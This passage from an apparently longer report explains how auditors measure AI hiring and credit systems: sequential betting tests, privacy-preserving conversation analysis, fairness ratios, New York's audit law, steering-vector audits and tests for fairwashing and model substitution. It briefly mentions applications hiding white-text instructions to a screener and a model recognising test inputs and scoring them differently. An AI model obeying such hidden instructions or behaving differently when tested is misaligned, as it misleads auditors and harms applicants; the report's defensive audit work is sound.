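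An auditor could use the method to study applications that hide instructions to the screener in white text. The auditor would write 1,000 such applications and submit each one several hundred times to see how often it gets an undeserved pass. With grey-box access, the auditor can sometimes use token probabilities instead of repeated runs, as the researchers did in most of their experiments.

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts, and the researchers tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. It also works only if ordinary cases contain some sign of the extreme ones, so it would fail on Screener B's rowing-club rule.

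### Checking as new cases arrive

A rate measured last year may no longer be accurate after the employer changes a prompt or applicants learn new ways to game the screener. Brundage and colleagues therefore want continuous automated monitoring of the parts of a system that change quickly. But frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests each month's data separately with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a screener that complies all year has about a 46 percent chance of failing at least once.

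Chugg and colleagues avoid this problem with a method based on betting. They designed it to detect differences between groups, but the same idea works for a single rate. Suppose the employer claims that the software misreads at most 1 percent of résumés. An imaginary skeptic starts with $1 and bets against the claim on each new file. After each file, the skeptic's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(x − 0.01)

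where *x* is 1 for a misread résumé and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ at 2, each clean file multiplies the money by 0.98, and each misread one multiplies it by 2.98. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, the gains and losses balance on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the skeptic has at most a 5 percent chance of *ever* reaching $20. The auditor can look after every file and reject the claim as soon as the skeptic has $20. If the true rate is 3 percent, this will usually happen within a few hundred files.

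Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. The conventional tests raised far too many false alarms unless they were corrected for the repetition, and with that correction they were usually slower than betting to detect a real difference. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, and their method still detected the change because it adjusts the size of each bet based on earlier results. With a fixed bet, the skeptic could lose nearly everything during a long compliant period and take much longer to notice a later fault.

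Small violations still take a lot of data to detect. Halving the gap between the true rate and the permitted one roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. If the skeptic never reaches $20, that doesn't prove the employer complies.

### When outsiders see only summaries

All these methods require someone to label real cases, and users may have good reason not to want strangers reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies the use of its Claude models without having people read the conversations. A model answers the same question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Software groups similar answers, and another model writes a title and summary for each group. The system then drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes summaries that contain private information.

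In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the 3 million needed to support a claim of one in a million would cost about $1,500. But with a 6 percent error rate, errors would far outnumber real cases of an event that affects 0.07 percent of users, and dropping small groups can remove rare events entirely. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio can't prove that a behavior is absent and isn't useful for finding rare ones.

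Clio can still help find another system's errors. Anthropic used it to compare its safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications, and missed many translations of sexually explicit material. But the comparison treated the separate model's ratings as correct, so it could not reveal mistakes that the classifiers and the model both made.

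Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams chose their own questions and were free to publish unflattering results, but they saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

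Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", the model will report a fault in every one, and the results will overstate the problem. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. In Stanford's study, these categories covered 4.28 percent of conversations, about sixty times the 0.07 percent in OpenAI's estimate. The pilot excluded business and API customers, so it would not have included a hiring system like the employer's.

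Researchers also disagree about how well such systems protect users. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that layered safeguards like Clio's aren't enough without formal privacy guarantees. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) introduced Google's alternative in *Urania*. It offers such a guarantee through differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published results would be nearly the same with or without any one conversation. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to requests for Google's Nano Banana image tool and reports summaries of groups and totals from multiple-choice questions. But stronger privacy generally requires more noise, which makes small counts less reliable, so the rarest events remain the hardest to measure.

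An auditor who sees only summaries can't relabel a case, estimate the judge's error rates or check whether a few users account for most of the results. If the company mixed several thousand invented conversations with known labels into the data, the auditor could at least see how many of them the system classified correctly, without reading real users' messages. But invented conversations may be easier to classify than real ones.

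## Comparing outcomes between groups and finding their cause

The sampling methods for a single rate also work for comparing two groups, but the auditor has to choose a measure of the difference. Suppose that last year 30 percent of men and 27 percent of women scored 70 or more on the employer's screener. The demographic parity gap is the difference between these pass rates, or 3 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's pass rate divided by the pass rate of the most successful group:

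27% / 30% = 0.90

Which of two systems looks worse can depend on which measure the auditor uses. If one system passes 90 percent of men and 75 percent of women, the gap is 15 points and the ratio is 0.83. If another passes 3 percent of men and 2.2 percent of women, the gap is less than 1 point but the ratio is 0.73. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts passes or rejections. The employer's screener rejects 70 percent of men and 73 percent of women, a ratio of 0.96.

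In its guidelines, the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces US laws against job discrimination, generally treats an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact on a group. The employer's ratio of 0.90 passes this four-fifths rule. But a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

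With 10,000 applicants of each sex, the employer's gap is 3 points, plus or minus 1.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With 200 of each, the gap is 3 points, plus or minus 9, and the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.66 to 1.23, so the sample is too small to show which sex the screener favors.

The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission of the guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, though the agency had not yet issued the final rule. DLA Piper's *US federal* reports that the Justice Department has concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, but advises employers to keep monitoring adverse impact. Without the guidelines, auditors could calculate the same ratio but would need another source for the threshold.

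### Why some fairness measures conflict

Pass rates don't measure whether the right people passed. To measure errors, the auditor needs an independent judgment of who is qualified, perhaps from experienced recruiters who haven't seen the scores. Suppose the recruiters judge 40 percent of men and 36 percent of women to be qualified. These shares are the base rates.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
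| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 2,400 | 2,160 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 600 | 540 |
| Pass rate | 30% | 27% |
| Share of qualified applicants who pass | 60% | 60% |
| Share of passing applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants who pass | 10% | 8.4% |

The screener looks fair by two of these measures. Qualified men and women are equally likely to pass, and men and women who pass are equally likely to be qualified. But women pass less often overall, and unqualified men are more likely to pass than unqualified women. This last difference is a gap in false-positive rates, one of several error-rate gaps an auditor might report.

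The employer can't remove every difference by adjusting the screener. If the screener passed another 100 unqualified women, the false-positive rate would be 10 percent for both sexes. But then 77 percent of the women who passed would be qualified, compared with 80 percent of the men, and the pass rates would still differ by 2 points. If it instead passed 240 more qualified women and 60 more unqualified ones, the pass rates would match at 30 percent. But then 67 percent of qualified women would pass, compared with 60 percent of qualified men.

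A little algebra shows why. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of its qualified applicants who pass, and *s* the share of its passing applicants who are qualified. Qualified passes make up *qt* of the group, so unqualified passes make up *qt*(1 − *s*)/*s*. Dividing by the unqualified share gives the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = t × (q / (1 − q)) × ((1 − s) / s)

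If *t* and *s* are the same for both groups but *q* differs, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless no unqualified applicant passes or no qualified applicant does. When base rates differ, the groups can have both equal pass rates and equal error rates only if qualified and unqualified applicants have the same chance of passing, which would make the screener useless.

In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica and the tool's developer used different standards of fairness. An imperfect tool generally can't meet both if recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups, so an auditor has to know which standard applies before calling the tool fair or unfair.

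The base rates may also be wrong. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 women are qualified, but the recruiters wrongly judged 400 of those 4,000 to be unqualified. If the screener rejected all 400, qualified women's true chance of passing was 54 percent, not the 60 percent the audit measured. The audit would have reported equal treatment because the recruiters and the screener made the same mistake.

Measuring error-rate gaps also takes far more work than measuring pass rates, which the auditor can calculate from logs. The recruiters would need to identify and label about 2,600 unqualified applicants of each sex to reduce the margin of error on the false-positive gap to about 1.6 points, the size of the gap itself.

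### How pooling hides differences

Overall pass rates can look fair even if the screener puts women at a disadvantage in every job. In the following example, most women apply for customer support jobs, where the pass rate is higher, and most men apply for engineering jobs.

| Job | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 2,800 of 8,000 (35%) | 0.70 |
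| Engineering | 2,000 of 8,000 (25%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 0.40 |
| Both | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 1.00 |

Pooling figures across jobs can also create a false impression of unequal chances. If men and women had equal chances within each job but women applied more often for the jobs with low pass rates, the pooled pass rate would be lower for women.

Combining demographic groups causes similar problems. A hypothetical pool has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If 34 percent of Black men and white women pass but only 20 percent of Black women and white men do, the pass rate is 27 percent for each sex and each race, even though Black women's impact ratio is 0.59 (20/34).

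A third kind of pooling combines the stages of hiring. Under the EEOC guidelines, if the whole process shows no adverse impact, federal agencies usually don't expect the employer to examine each stage. A screener that rejects too many women could therefore go unexamined if interviewers later favor the women who remain. An auditor assigned to the screener should still report its effect separately.

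However, splitting the data makes the results less reliable. If the auditor divides the employer's 200,000 applications by sex, seven racial or ethnic groups and fifty jobs, the average group contains fewer than 300 people. Testing all 700 groups, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each test, would flag about 35 of them even if the screener were fair. The auditor can limit false alarms by choosing the most important comparisons in advance and checking surprising results on new data.

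### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare outcomes between groups every year. Rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) require the audit to calculate a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The employer must then publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

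The auditor calculates the share of each group that advances or, if the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the share that scores above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. The law also requires these calculations for combinations of sex and race, which would show the low ratio for Black women in the example above. But it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing even a very low one.

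The median can be a poor substitute for the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose 51 percent of men and 49 percent of women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.96. If the employer reads only applications that score at least 70, and 30 percent of men but only 21 percent of women reach that score, the ratio at the cutoff is 0.70. An auditor who treated the screener as a scoring tool would report only the 0.96.

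Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, including 11 that had posted both.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer has to comply only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Others might not use such a tool, or might send the notice by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", in which an outsider can count the employers that visibly comply but can't calculate what share of the covered employers do.

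The published results may also be better than the unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in that study were below 0.8, but several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. This figure is more consistent with the earlier one than it looks, because the reports in the first study averaged about 30 ratios each, and a single low ratio is enough to count an audit in the 53 percent. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so an audit of sex alone would have missed them.

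Some of the audits had little connection to how employers used the tools. In 75 percent of the reports, auditors used historical data, which was collected while employers were using the tools. In 16 percent, they used other data, known as test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the rest. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results were unrelated to the tool. The law also lets employers pool historical data with other users of the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the audit.

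Missing data caused even wider uncertainty. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move each result by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that either all or none of them passed. In the hiring case, suppose another 2,000 people didn't state their sex. If all were women, women's pass rate would be somewhere between

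2,700 / 12,000 = 22.5%

and

4,700 / 12,000 = 39.2%

With men's rate fixed at 30 percent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.31. Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. That figure fell to 28 percent when the researchers instead assumed that applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the others.

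City officials did little to catch faulty audits. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. Since enforcement relied on complaints, misrouted calls could leave the department with nothing to investigate. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department kept incomplete records. It has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking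 employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

### From a difference to its cause

Neither a gap in pass rates nor equal pass rates can show by itself whether the screener used an applicant's sex. An auditor looking for a cause can start by finding where the gap arises, assuming that the recruiters' labels in the table of qualified and unqualified applicants are correct. If 40 percent of women had been qualified, as with men, and the pass rates of qualified and unqualified women had stayed the same, women's overall pass rate would have been 29.1 percent. About two of the gap's three percentage points therefore come from the different base rates, and about one comes from the lower pass rate of unqualified women. The screener might have passed fewer unqualified women because it penalizes women, or because their applications might have been weaker than those of unqualified men.

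Adding more controls doesn't necessarily show what causes a gap or whether it is fair. If the auditor compares only men and women with equally continuous careers, the gap may vanish because the screener penalizes career breaks and women have more of them. This would identify a likely way the screener disadvantages women, but would not show that the penalty is fair. An experiment that changes the applications can give stronger evidence about cause.

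### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor submits two versions of the same application that differ only in a name or pronoun. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 such pairs. In 960, both versions get the same result. In 28, only the man's version passes, and in 12, only the woman's does. If the change had no effect, the 40 split results should favor each sex about equally, and there would be only about a 2 percent chance of a split this uneven in either direction. The estimated effect is

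(28 − 12) / 1,000 = 1.6 percentage points

with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Comparing 1,000 unrelated men with 1,000 unrelated women would give a margin of about 4 points, because their applications would differ in many other ways. To see how much the scores vary on their own, the auditor can also submit some identical pairs.

The result applies only to the cue the auditor changed. In the employer's deployed system, a filter removes names before the application reaches the model, so both versions of a name pair would reach it as the same text. The test would show no effect of sex even if the model strongly favored men. The model could still infer an applicant's sex from proxies, which are details that tend to correlate with sex, such as a women's college or a sports team.

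Changing the proxies is harder. A first name can suggest age, class or ethnic background as well as sex. Some proxies, such as a career break or membership of a professional association, may also be relevant to the job. If the auditor changes several at once, the two versions may no longer describe equally qualified people.

The measured difference between groups can depend heavily on how an auditor indicates group membership. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) asked language models to judge whether 1,000 loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. When the profiles stated the applicant's sex, the model Llama-3.1-8B gave women a 0.7-point lower average probability of being a bad risk. When the profiles instead included names that belong almost entirely to one sex, the difference grew to 4.3 points. An auditor who tried only the words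 "male" and "female" might have concluded that sex hardly affected the model's judgments.

### Changing the concept inside the model

Cyberey and colleagues change the model's internal representation of sex or race instead of looking for better words. They use a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. A steering-vector audit needs white-box access and works as follows in the loan example.

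1. The auditor defines the requirement, which here is that sex should not affect the judgment of credit risk. The auditor then sets the applicant's sex to "unknown" in every profile, so that the text doesn't compete with the internal change.

2. The auditor gives the model a separate set of sentences with feminine, masculine or neutral associations. The model's own output probabilities show how strongly it associates each sentence with women or men. The auditor subtracts the average activations for neutral sentences from the others, weights the results by the strength of the association, and takes the difference between the feminine and masculine sides. This gives a candidate direction at each layer, or stage of the network's computation. More sentences, held back from the first step, help choose the best layer and set the vector's scale.

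3. The auditor runs each loan profile through the model and changes its activations at the chosen layer:

   h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the steering vector, and *v̂* is *v* scaled to length one. ρ measures how far the profile already leans toward the feminine or masculine side. Subtracting ρ*v̂* moves the activation to a neutral point, and adding λ*v* then moves it a chosen distance toward one side.

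4. The auditor repeats the run with λ at eleven values from −1, the masculine end, to 1, the feminine end. The remaining layers turn each altered activation into a judgment of credit risk.

5. The auditor fits a straight line to the results. Its slope measures how sensitive the judgment is to the concept, and the screener or loan model fails the requirement if the slope exceeds a threshold set in advance.

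For example, if the average probability of a bad rating falls from 42 percent at λ = −1 to 40 percent at 0 and 38 percent at 1, the slope is −2 points per unit of λ, but the probability changes by 4 points between −1 and 1. So the slope is not on quite the same scale as the gap in an ordinary paired test, which compares two versions of the input directly. A slope larger than the black-box gap is a reason to investigate, but the ratio between them doesn't measure how much bias the black-box test missed.

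### Results from four simulated decisions

Cyberey and colleagues tried the method on four simulated tasks with several small open-weights models, including versions specialized in law, finance and medicine. In the judicial task, a model decided whether to convict a defendant, or whether to impose a life or death sentence, using only a transcript of something the defendant had said. The credit task used the loan profiles. In the admissions task, a model assessed university applicants from their grades, activities, recommendation letters and first names. In the medical task, a model answered exam questions about patients.

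In the admissions and medical tasks, both methods gave group differences below 1 point for most models. This is evidence that steering doesn't show a large bias in every task. The credit results were different. Negative numbers in the table mean a lower probability of a bad rating for women.

| Credit model | Sex stated in text | Names used almost only by one sex | Slope from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
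| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

For a fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, stating the applicant's sex and steering both gave differences between 1 and 2 points. For Fin-Llama3, the two methods gave opposite results about which sex the model favored, and the results using names supported the steering result.

In the judicial task, the researchers ran two text-based tests. One compared statements in African American Language, a dialect common among Black Americans, with equivalents in the mainstream English that white Americans commonly speak. The other stated the speaker's race directly. The researchers also built two steering vectors for race from different collections of writing. A positive number means more convictions for Black defendants or, for the steering vectors, a positive slope toward the model's representation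 of Black identity.

| Judicial model | Dialect changed | Race stated | First steering vector | Second steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul-7B | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

Steering suggested a bias against Black defendants in every model, but when the text stated the speaker's race, every model convicted Black defendants less often than white ones. The steering results were more consistent, but consistent results can share the same error. The researchers used text in the two dialects to represent race in the first vector, so it may partly capture informal writing. The large result for Saul-7B, a legal model, fell from 19.7 to 4.6 with the second vector, which came from a different layer and had a different scale. The results are therefore stronger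 evidence that Saul-7B is sensitive to the concept than of how sensitive it is.

### Checking what steering measured

For the first validity check, Cyberey and colleagues took names from US Social Security records, which show how many girls and boys received each one. They measured how far each name moved the model along the steering vector for sex and compared this with the share of girls among the babies given that name. The correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. More feminine names also led to fewer bad credit ratings in all four models, as predicted from the steering results.

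This is good evidence that the vector captures something about sex that also affects decisions when only the text changes. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the names. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 4.3 points with names used almost entirely by one sex, but only 1.3 points when the set also included names that were at least about 90 percent male or female. The steering slope was closer to the 4.3-point result than to the 1.3-point result.

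In the second check, the researchers tested whether steering also disturbed the model's use of legitimate information, such as credit history. They calculated how much of the variation in the output each variable explained by itself:

Sᵢ = variance of the average output at each value of variable i / total variance of the output

If steering changed only the concept of sex, these shares should have stayed almost the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share for credit history went from 0.33 to 0.34. Among the five most important variables for each credit model, steering changed no share by more than 0.01. Stating the applicant's sex in the text changed shares by up to 0.02, and including a name changed them by up to 0.07. The calculation assumes that the variables are independent, which isn't quite true of the loan data. It also measures each variable's influence separately, so it could miss a change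 in how the model combines them.

Steering may put the model into states that never occur in ordinary use, and neither check fully rules this out. The auditor adds the same shift at every token, including those for the loan amount and the applicant's savings. The auditor sets the scale using sentences chosen to evoke a person's sex, so a typical loan profile may never lean as far toward male or female. The method also assumes that a single straight direction represents the concept, which may be inaccurate for sex and even more so for race.

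An auditor can reduce this problem by measuring where real applications fall along the steering vector before changing anything. Suppose they range from −0.3 to 0.3. With a slope of −5.1, the predicted difference across that range would be about 3 points, compared with the 10 points between λ = −1 and 1. The auditor could then test only within the observed range to check whether the slope is the same there. An effect that appears only outside that range can't explain last year's gap, though it might matter if the applicants or prompts change.

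Steering also doesn't identify which words in an application trigger the effect. To find them, the auditor of the hiring system could mask one possible cue at a time in the original text and score the applications again. Suppose masking career breaks raises women's pass rate from 27 to 29 percent and leaves men's at 30. Career breaks would then account for about two points of the three-point gap, even if the model never represented an applicant's sex. Under the EEOC guidelines, if the gap counted as adverse impact, the employer would generally need evidence that penalizing those breaks helps predict how well people do the job.

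## Checking that the audited system is the one people use

Paired tests, steering and masking all measure the system the auditor queries, but applicants may be dealing with a different one. The employer could give the auditor results that its live screener never produced, or change the system prompt a month after the audit. The model could also detect that the auditor's applications are a test and score them differently, even if the employer has changed nothing.

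### When the company controls the auditor's view

Fairwashing means making a system look compliant to an auditor when the system in use is not. It is easiest when the auditor's only source of data is a dedicated interface provided by the company. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that if the company also knows the auditor's queries and fairness measure, the auditor can't detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold.

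To prove this, suppose the employer must show an impact ratio of at least 0.80. If the live screener meets that standard on the auditor's queries, the employer can answer honestly and pass. If it doesn't, the employer can return a different set of answers that does, if one exists. A fair screener could have given the same answers, so they don't reveal the manipulation. If no passing set exists, every screener would fail and the audit could never clear anyone.

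Sending more queries through the same interface doesn't help, because the argument applies to any number of queries. The result describes what a dishonest company could do, but doesn't show how many companies do it. In practice, the two views of a system sometimes differ. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite researchers who found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections. Ordinary software faults can also cause such discrepancies.

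### What a second source adds

An auditor who can see some of the live results can compare them with the answers from the audit interface. Suppose the live screener passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.70. To show the auditor a ratio of 0.80, the employer would have to report passes for 30 women whom the live screener rejected. If the auditor obtains the live results for 100 of the 1,000 women, chosen at random, there is about a 96 percent chance that the sample includes at least one of those 30.

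One contradiction would settle the matter if the two sources always agreed when the employer was honest. But the screener's scores vary from run to run, and the auditor may have trouble matching records from different sources. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore allow for honest mismatches. If the auditor's matching is correct for a share *p* of cases, and the company has changed a share γ of the answers, then

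expected mismatch rate = γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

With *p* at 94 percent, an honest employer would produce mismatches in 6 percent of cases. If an employer changed the results of 3 percent of women, the rate would rise to about 8.6 percent. The auditor would need live results for roughly 560 women to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that increase, with a 5 percent risk of accusing an honest employer.

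Larger manipulations are easier to catch. The researchers simulated a company whose model predicted people's incomes from US census data. The model's true impact ratio was only 0.24. The simulated auditor had to guess each person's sex from a first name, and was right 94.2 percent of the time. Using 127 of its 750 queries as cross-checks, the auditor detected the manipulation 70 percent of the time.

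The company must not control either the second source or the auditor's estimate of how often mismatches occur without deception. If the auditor accepts the employer's assurance that 9 percent of records normally disagree, the extra mismatches in the example will look like noise.

### When the company chooses the sample

A company can also mislead an auditor by choosing which records to hand over. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied how a company could submit a sample with an acceptable impact ratio when its full data has a much lower one. They used several optimization methods to build such samples while keeping them as close as possible to the full data. They then took the role of a regulator with all the data and used seven statistical tests to check whether each sample could plausibly be a random draw from it.

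The table shows the highest impact ratio that any sample reached without failing one of the seven tests.

| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No undetected gain |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
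| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The tests prevented the simulated company from reaching 0.80 in four of the seven datasets. Two of the others had true ratios just under 0.70, so a small distortion was enough to reach 0.80. In the bank data, only about 1 percent of cases had the outcome the model predicts, so changing a few records had a large effect on the ratio. Doubling the sample size made undetected manipulation harder in every dataset.

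These tests have a limited role, because a regulator with the full data could calculate the true ratio. They are mainly useful for showing that the company submitted a misleading sample. An auditor who has only the sample can't run them. Lafargue and colleagues recommend large samples and advise auditors not to let the company choose the records. In the hiring case, the auditor can draw applications at random from the complete log, after checking the log's length against the developer's invoices.

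### Testing whether an interface serves the expected model

Even an honest audit describes the system only as it was on the day of the audit. The employer in the example gets its model from a provider, which might later compress it, replace it or send some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that even subtle changes such as these might affect a model's safety or introduce biases.

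*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a way to check from outside whether a provider's API serves the expected model. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several replies to each prompt from both. Even identical models will usually give different replies to the same prompt, so the auditor compares the two collections of replies with a two-sample test.

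The test that worked best counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. The auditor calculates the average number of matches within each collection and between the two, and combines them into a distance:

distance = matches within reference + matches within API − 2 × matches between them

If replies match at 12 positions on average in all three comparisons, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If the API's replies match each other at 14 positions but match the reference at only 9, the distance is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 8, the auditor can pool all the replies, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance for each split. If fewer than 5 percent of the splits give a distance of 8 or more, the auditor concludes that the two models differ.

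In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a typical change 77.4 percent of the time (its median power). The changes included compression and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text. The test was much less likely to detect a mild loss of numerical precision. It almost always detected a swap between different model families, but it detected only about 75 percent of swaps between similar Llama models.

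Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. At the significance level they used, chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one flag. Some flagged endpoints were further from Meta's published model than an entirely different model would have been. All of Together.ai's endpoints passed, and Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded that company.

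A flag means that the outputs differ, which doesn't prove dishonesty or poor quality. In a coding test, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. The method needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can get only if the developer has published the weights. For a closed model, the auditor can save replies on the day of the audit and compare later replies with them. This can detect a change since the audit, but can't show that the API was serving the right model during the audit.

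### Newer tests and what they miss

Several later methods address weaknesses in the original test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one reply per prompt from the API, which the auditor compares with about 100 replies from a local copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) requires the auditor to know the provider's random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. An identical model using the same seed should produce almost the same text, so the auditor can check individual replies.

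A harder problem is that honest providers serve the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts. Auditors who flag every difference will raise false alarms, but they may miss a real substitution if they allow for all of these differences.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. The auditor uses a local copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each reply is:

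z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The auditor then finds the temperature at which the average *z* is closest to zero, which removes most of the shift that a provider's settings cause across all replies. Replies from a substitute model tend to still be surprising at any temperature. The auditor flags the endpoint if more replies have a *z* above 3 than an honest provider's settings would explain.

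The company tested the method on 26 endpoints that it considered honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. It also simulated providers that sent 10 percent of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the method almost never detected it in one of them. For comparison, the company adapted Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test to tolerate the same honest differences, and neither detected any of the 10 percent substitutions.

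Auditors can also monitor for changes without a copy of the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely first tokens. With the temperature at zero, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to its weights usually makes it give the same one every time. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. At the prices the researchers paid, hourly monitoring would cost about 50 cents per endpoint a year.

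Confirming a suspected change is harder. When Chauvin and colleagues contacted providers about changes they had found in an earlier study of 189 endpoints, two didn't reply and two declined to share details.

The risk of substitution may be higher with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to provide access to official models and found that 187 academic papers had used them. An audit of three of these services found widespread differences from the official APIs, and some endpoints appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised.

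All these tests concern the model or its API, but people may use the model through a product with its own settings. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three product changes in March and April 2026 that made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, perform worse. One reduced the default amount of reasoning, and another added an instruction to be less wordy. The weights and the API were unaffected, so even a perfect test of either would have missed the problems. Anthropic says its own evaluations didn't reproduce them at first.

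To check the whole screener, the auditor can save 40 applications on the day of the audit, submit each one ten times through the employer's ordinary upload page and repeat this every month. If scores for the same application vary by about 3 points, a shift of half a point in the overall average would be unlikely to be due to chance. These tests would detect changes to the text extraction and system prompt as well as the model, as long as they affect the scores of these 40 applications. The auditor would have to check the cutoff separately, because changing it doesn't change the scores.

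### When the model recognizes a test

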